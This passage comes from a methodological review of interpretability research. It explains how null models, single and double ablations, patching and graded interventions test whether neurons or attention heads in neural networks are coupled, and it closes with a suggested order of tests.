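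With 100 random networks as null models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101. Testing all 499,500 pairs at the Bonferroni threshold would take about 10 million random networks. Testing a single summary, such as the share of pairs that correlate above 0.5, is more practical, but a significant result then applies to the whole network, not to any particular pair.

### Which null model answers which question

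*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several null models besides fully random weights and notes that they answer different questions. For a correlation between neurons A and B, the main options are these:

| Null model | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| A's activations on one text, B's on another | Could this be chance, given how each neuron drifts within a text? |
| Random weights throughout | Would the architecture and the inputs produce correlations this strong without training? |
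| Trained token vectors, random layers after them | Do the learned token vectors already account for it? |
| Random weights in one block | Does it depend on what that block learned? |
| An earlier training checkpoint | Had it already appeared by then? |
| Random rotation of a layer's activations | Is it specific to these neurons, or would arbitrary directions do as well? |
| Two separately trained networks | How much can shared inputs and training data produce without a connection? |

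The choice of baseline can matter a great deal. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* predicted the coordinates of places from the activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model. The token vectors alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Adding random layers on top of them lowered it to about 0.38, while the trained layers raised it slightly. The model's last layer seems to contain an impressive map of the world when compared with guessing, but the comparison with random layers shows that most of that map was already in the token vectors.

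However, a random network is a poor null model for coupling, because its units still feed into each other, so changing one changes others. Kim and Lim's ratio for adjacent layers was already 0.35 at Pythia-410M's random starting weights. Exceeding this baseline suggests that training strengthened a relation between two units, but it does not show that one influences the other. Two neurons that have each learned to respond to French would also exceed it.

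### Changing one component and measuring the other

The direct test is to keep the input fixed, change A, and record B. Any difference in B then comes from the change to A, so the researcher needs no significance test for that input. The researcher does need statistics to generalise the result to other inputs.

In a transformer, almost any change to an early component slightly alters everything after it, partly because the network rescales the whole residual stream before each layer uses it. The size of the effect on B therefore means little without a comparison, such as the effect of equally large changes to random components in the same layer.

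The result also depends on how A is changed. A researcher can ablate A or patch it, replacing its activation with the one it has on a different input. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) compared patching with zeroing and found a clear gap between their effects in all five cases. The paper treats them as different operations rather than two estimates of the same quantity.

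Interventions often disagree with observational measures. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy in a language model, found one influential attention head only by ablation, because the head was not unusual on any of six measures of its attention pattern and output. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) found the opposite error in a model of gene activity. The heads whose attention best matched known gene regulation looked important, but removing them did not significantly affect the model's predictions, while removing 20 random heads did.

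### Removing two components together

Changing A and measuring B can't detect every coupling. Two heads in the same layer never receive each other's output, yet each may matter more or less depending on whether the other is present. To find out, a researcher measures the loss $L$ four times: with neither component removed, with each removed alone, and with both removed. The interaction is

$$I = L(\text{both}) - L(a) - L(b) + L(\text{none}).$$

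This is the same calculation as epistasis in the spring networks. Three patterns illustrate it:

| Relation | Neither removed | Only a | Only b | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate contributions | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Each backs up the other | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| The network needs both | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 |

In the second row, the interaction is 3.0 − 2.1 − 2.1 + 2.0 = 0.8. This is the difference between the effect of removing a after b is gone, which adds 0.9, and the effect of removing a while b is present, which adds 0.1. Someone who tested the components only one at a time would have dismissed both, because removing either one alone adds just 0.1.

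Removing either of the jet classifier's two supposedly redundant heads lowers the margin less once the other is gone (an interaction of −1.512). Perhaps one head's output causes errors in later layers unless the other head corrects it.

Part of the confusion comes from the word "redundancy", which different papers use for interactions of opposite sign. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) uses it when removing two features together has less effect than the sum of removing each separately, which would make the interaction negative. All 20 pairs in an earlier companion study showed this pattern. It can occur because both features carry the same signal downstream or because one feeds the other, so the sign alone does not show how they are related.

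Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured the same quantity by patching heads in GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". They scored it by the margin between the correct name and the wrong one. They paired the heads that detect the repeated name with the heads that use this information, and all 36 pairs had a negative interaction, as one would expect of a chain.

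Patching all 144 heads together lowered the margin by 3.68, less than the 4.75 from patching only the 26 heads of the known circuit. The other 118 heads help the model when the circuit is intact but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is patched.

The size of an interaction also depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose that two heads each add 3 to the margin between two possible answers, and neither affects the other. Removing them one at a time lowers the margin from 6 to 3 to 0, so the interaction is zero on this scale. The loss, $\ln(1+e^{-\text{margin}})$, rises from 0.002 to 0.049 to 0.693, which gives an interaction of 0.60. Each head matters more to the loss when the other is missing, but only because the loss is a curved function of the margin. To find out whether two components interact inside the network, researchers should repeat the calculation with the margin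 or with the activation of a later component.

The measured interaction can also depend on the strength of the ablation. *Structure is not mechanism* (2026) examined two rows of MLP weights in DNABERT-2, a model of DNA sequences. The interaction was 2.01 when both rows were removed completely and 0.05 when both were suppressed at a strength of 0.5. If the interaction were proportional to the product of the two changes, halving both would have left about 0.50. Much of the coupling therefore appears only under strong suppression. Adding pairwise terms still improved predictions for combinations of ablations not used in fitting.

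Some networks give less clear results. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) measured interactions in 184 pairs drawn from the 30 most important neurons in one language model, and in 43 pairs from the top 20 in another. The interactions were noisy and did not provide a useful correction to a ranking that adds the neurons' individual effects, so the paper kept that ranking.

### Redundancy and self-repair

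Suppose units A and B both copy an input $X$, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Removing either unit alone doesn't change the output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses this example to show how an intervention can leave an explanation ambiguous, because a circuit with only A, one with only B and one with both reproduce the output equally well. Removing both units shows that the output depends on them. Setting A to 1 when $X$ is 0 also reveals a dependency, because the output changes to 1.

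The same thing happens in GPT-2 small, where Vaidyanathan and colleagues studied a head that helps copy the correct name into the answer. When they ran the model on an altered prompt and restored only this head's original activation, the margin rose by 2.58. When they ran the original prompt and replaced only this head's activation, the margin fell by 0.29. A researcher who used only the second test would rank the head twelfth instead of first.

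Sometimes other components change what they do after an ablation, which researchers call self-repair. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed the three main heads that copy the name. The margin fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their usual outputs lowered the margin by a further 0.57, which confirms that their response caused the repair. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

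Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component while the network is intact, with the same activation, the same gradient and no effect when removed. They therefore score each head by how much its ablation effect grows once the main heads have been removed. This growth combines all the interactions between that head and the removed group, including those among three or more heads, so each interaction doesn't have to be tested separately.

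They judged each score by the probability that it ranked a known backup head above another head. This probability was 0.941 for their method and 0.665 for the best score based only on the intact model. To check whether the result depended on which heads were removed, they searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the main heads in depth and in how much their removal harmed the model. Removing these sets instead of the main heads lowered the probability to 0.40, slightly worse than guessing.

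A correlational ranking, based on which heads are active together, did surprisingly well, scoring 0.93, almost the same as the ablation method. The two methods differed more when Gong and colleagues removed the top eight heads from each ranking along with the main heads, and compared the result with removing the known backups. The margin was off by 0.99 for the ablation method, 1.79 for co-activation, and 1.24 for random heads. The ablation method's lead over random heads on this measure is therefore modest, and the paper's description of a close match is generous. The ablation method's advantage was clearer when they compared the model's full output probabilities.

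Whether a head counts as a backup also depends on the intervention. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced activations with those from another prompt, they found that three of the four heads most similar to the main heads barely interacted with them, by 0.02 at most. Gong and colleagues ablated the heads instead.

### Varying the size of the intervention

Removing a component gives one point on a curve. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, measured several. They asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and found one or two "core" neurons in each that carried slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. Every statement had a partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. If a core neuron's activation is $a$ on the statement and $a'$ on its partner, they set it to

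$$a(\lambda) = \frac{a+a'}{2} - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,(a'-a).$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the neuron keeps its normal value, at 0 it carries no information about which statement is true, and at −1 it has its partner's value.

On this scale, ordinary ablation looks arbitrary. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Setting it to zero corresponds to $\lambda = -2$ for the true statement, which reverses the original signal and goes well beyond swapping the two values. For the false statement, it corresponds to $\lambda = 2$, which strengthens the original signal.

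Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much each of 81 later components supported the correct answer at each setting. They fitted a straight line,

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda,$$

where the slope $\gamma$ is the strength of the coupling to the core. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 components, after a correction that limited false findings to 5%. Lines fitted at three settings predicted the response at two others with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model. Those two settings lay between the fitted ones, so, as they acknowledge, the result shows a smooth response but does not rule out other smooth curves. Beyond $\lambda = -1$ the response levels off.

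For 52 of the 68 components, the slope was negative. Ahmad and colleagues call these components counterweights because they oppose the core's signal even in the intact model. On this account, self-repair occurs because deleting the core removes the signal that the counterweight was opposing, so the opposition stops. The straight lines support this explanation over a backup suddenly switching on, at least for small changes. In GPT-2 small, however, only seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule, so some backups may work differently.

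In one of the exceptions, a head's response first fell and then rose as $\lambda$ changed. The researchers also fixed a second head, which lies between the first and the core. The response then became almost perfectly linear and its slope nearly quadrupled, because the second head had been masking most of the coupling.

They also compared the measured couplings with the weights. For each component, they calculated how closely the direction the core writes aligns with the directions the component reads, relative to 2,000 random units in the same layer. The rank correlation between this alignment and slope size was 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. This is better evidence than a match between weights and activations, because the couplings come from interventions.

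The researchers note that the alignment ranks couplings but does not predict their values, and that it cannot distinguish a counterweight from a component that passes the signal on. It covers only components after the core and only direct connections, not those that work by changing where a head attends. It correlates as strongly with a component's effect in the intact model as with the coupling, so they do not claim that it measures the coupling in isolation. They tested all four models on a single task and had chosen components that promote or suppress words about truth and falsehood.

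### A test against known wiring

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) looked for errors in such methods by applying them to a chip whose design is completely known. They simulated the MOS 6502, used in the Apple I and an early Atari console, while it started up three video games, and analysed its 3,510 transistors as if they were neurons.

One study used Granger causality to infer influences between five parts of a chip. This method tests whether one signal's past improves the prediction of another beyond what the other signal's own past provides.

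| Inferred from activity | Actual design |
|---|---|
| The registers influence the accumulator | Correct |
| The decoder influences the status bits | Correct |
| Two parts of the decoder communicate (*Donkey Kong*) | Wrong: they work independently |
| The accumulator does not influence the registers (*Pitfall*) | Wrong: it does |

The method therefore inferred a false connection and missed a real one, even with no noise and unlimited data. Das and Fiete found the same kind of false connection in simulated neural circuits.

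Interventions were more reliable but not very informative, because showing that a component matters for a task does not show what it does. Removing a single transistor had no effect in 1,565 cases and stopped all three games in 1,560. Removing any one of the rest stopped only some of the games, but these transistors are not specific to a game such as Donkey Kong. They perform elementary operations, such as addition, that a game happens to need.

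Neural networks differ from chips in ways that may limit the comparison. Engineers design a processor so that each part has one job, while training or evolution spreads a function over many units. Neurons also have far more inputs than transistors and give graded responses. Jonas and Kording accept that brains differ from processors in such ways and that one should be careful about generalising, but they argue that nothing about these differences suggests the methods should work better on brains.

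The differences can even make the inference less reliable. *Robustness and fault tolerance make brains harder to study* (Srinivasan and Stevens, 2011) discusses a model of the small, well-mapped circuit that controls a crab's stomach. Granger causality recovered the model's connections correctly when the neurons fired irregularly, but reported a nonexistent one when they fired in their natural rhythm. Srinivasan and Stevens attribute the error to the circuit's fault tolerance, because several wirings could produce the same rhythm. The chip's error rates should not be applied to a language model, but the reply is no reason to expect lower ones.

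A neural network with known wiring would be a closer test, and researchers can build one by compiling a program directly into a transformer's weights. But Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that in 99 of 129 such networks, no component's effect depended on the state of the rest of the network. A method could score perfectly on these networks and still fail on trained ones, where such interactions are common.

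### An order of tests

The statistical tests need only recorded activations and can cover every pair, while double ablation takes a separate run for each pair. It therefore makes sense to start with the cheap tests and apply the others to the pairs that remain:

| Test | What a researcher can claim if the pair passes |
|---|---|
| The correlation survives a correction, with whole texts as the unit, and recurs in new texts | A and B vary together on this kind of text |
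| It is stronger than in random or partly random networks | Training contributed to the relation |
| Changing A by several amounts changes B more than equal changes to random components do | A influences B on these inputs, directly or through other components |
| The effect remains when the components in between are held fixed | A influences B directly |
| Removing both has a different effect from the sum of the separate removals, by more than in matched random pairs | How much one matters to the output depends on the other |
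| The measured effects predict the results of new interventions on new inputs | The description holds beyond the cases used to find it |

A pair can fail an earlier test and still pass a later one. For example, two heads in the same layer cannot influence each other, but they can pass the double ablation. Deng and colleagues steered a whole group of SAE features, which tests the group's effect on the answer but not the relations between the features.

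Researchers should also skip the first two tests when they have another reason to suspect a coupling, such as closely aligned weights or a component whose removal does less harm than expected. Couplings that involve exclusive-or, cancelling influences or dormant backups could all fail the test for correlation, and a strict correction for 499,500 comparisons makes researchers even more likely to discard a real coupling before they intervene.
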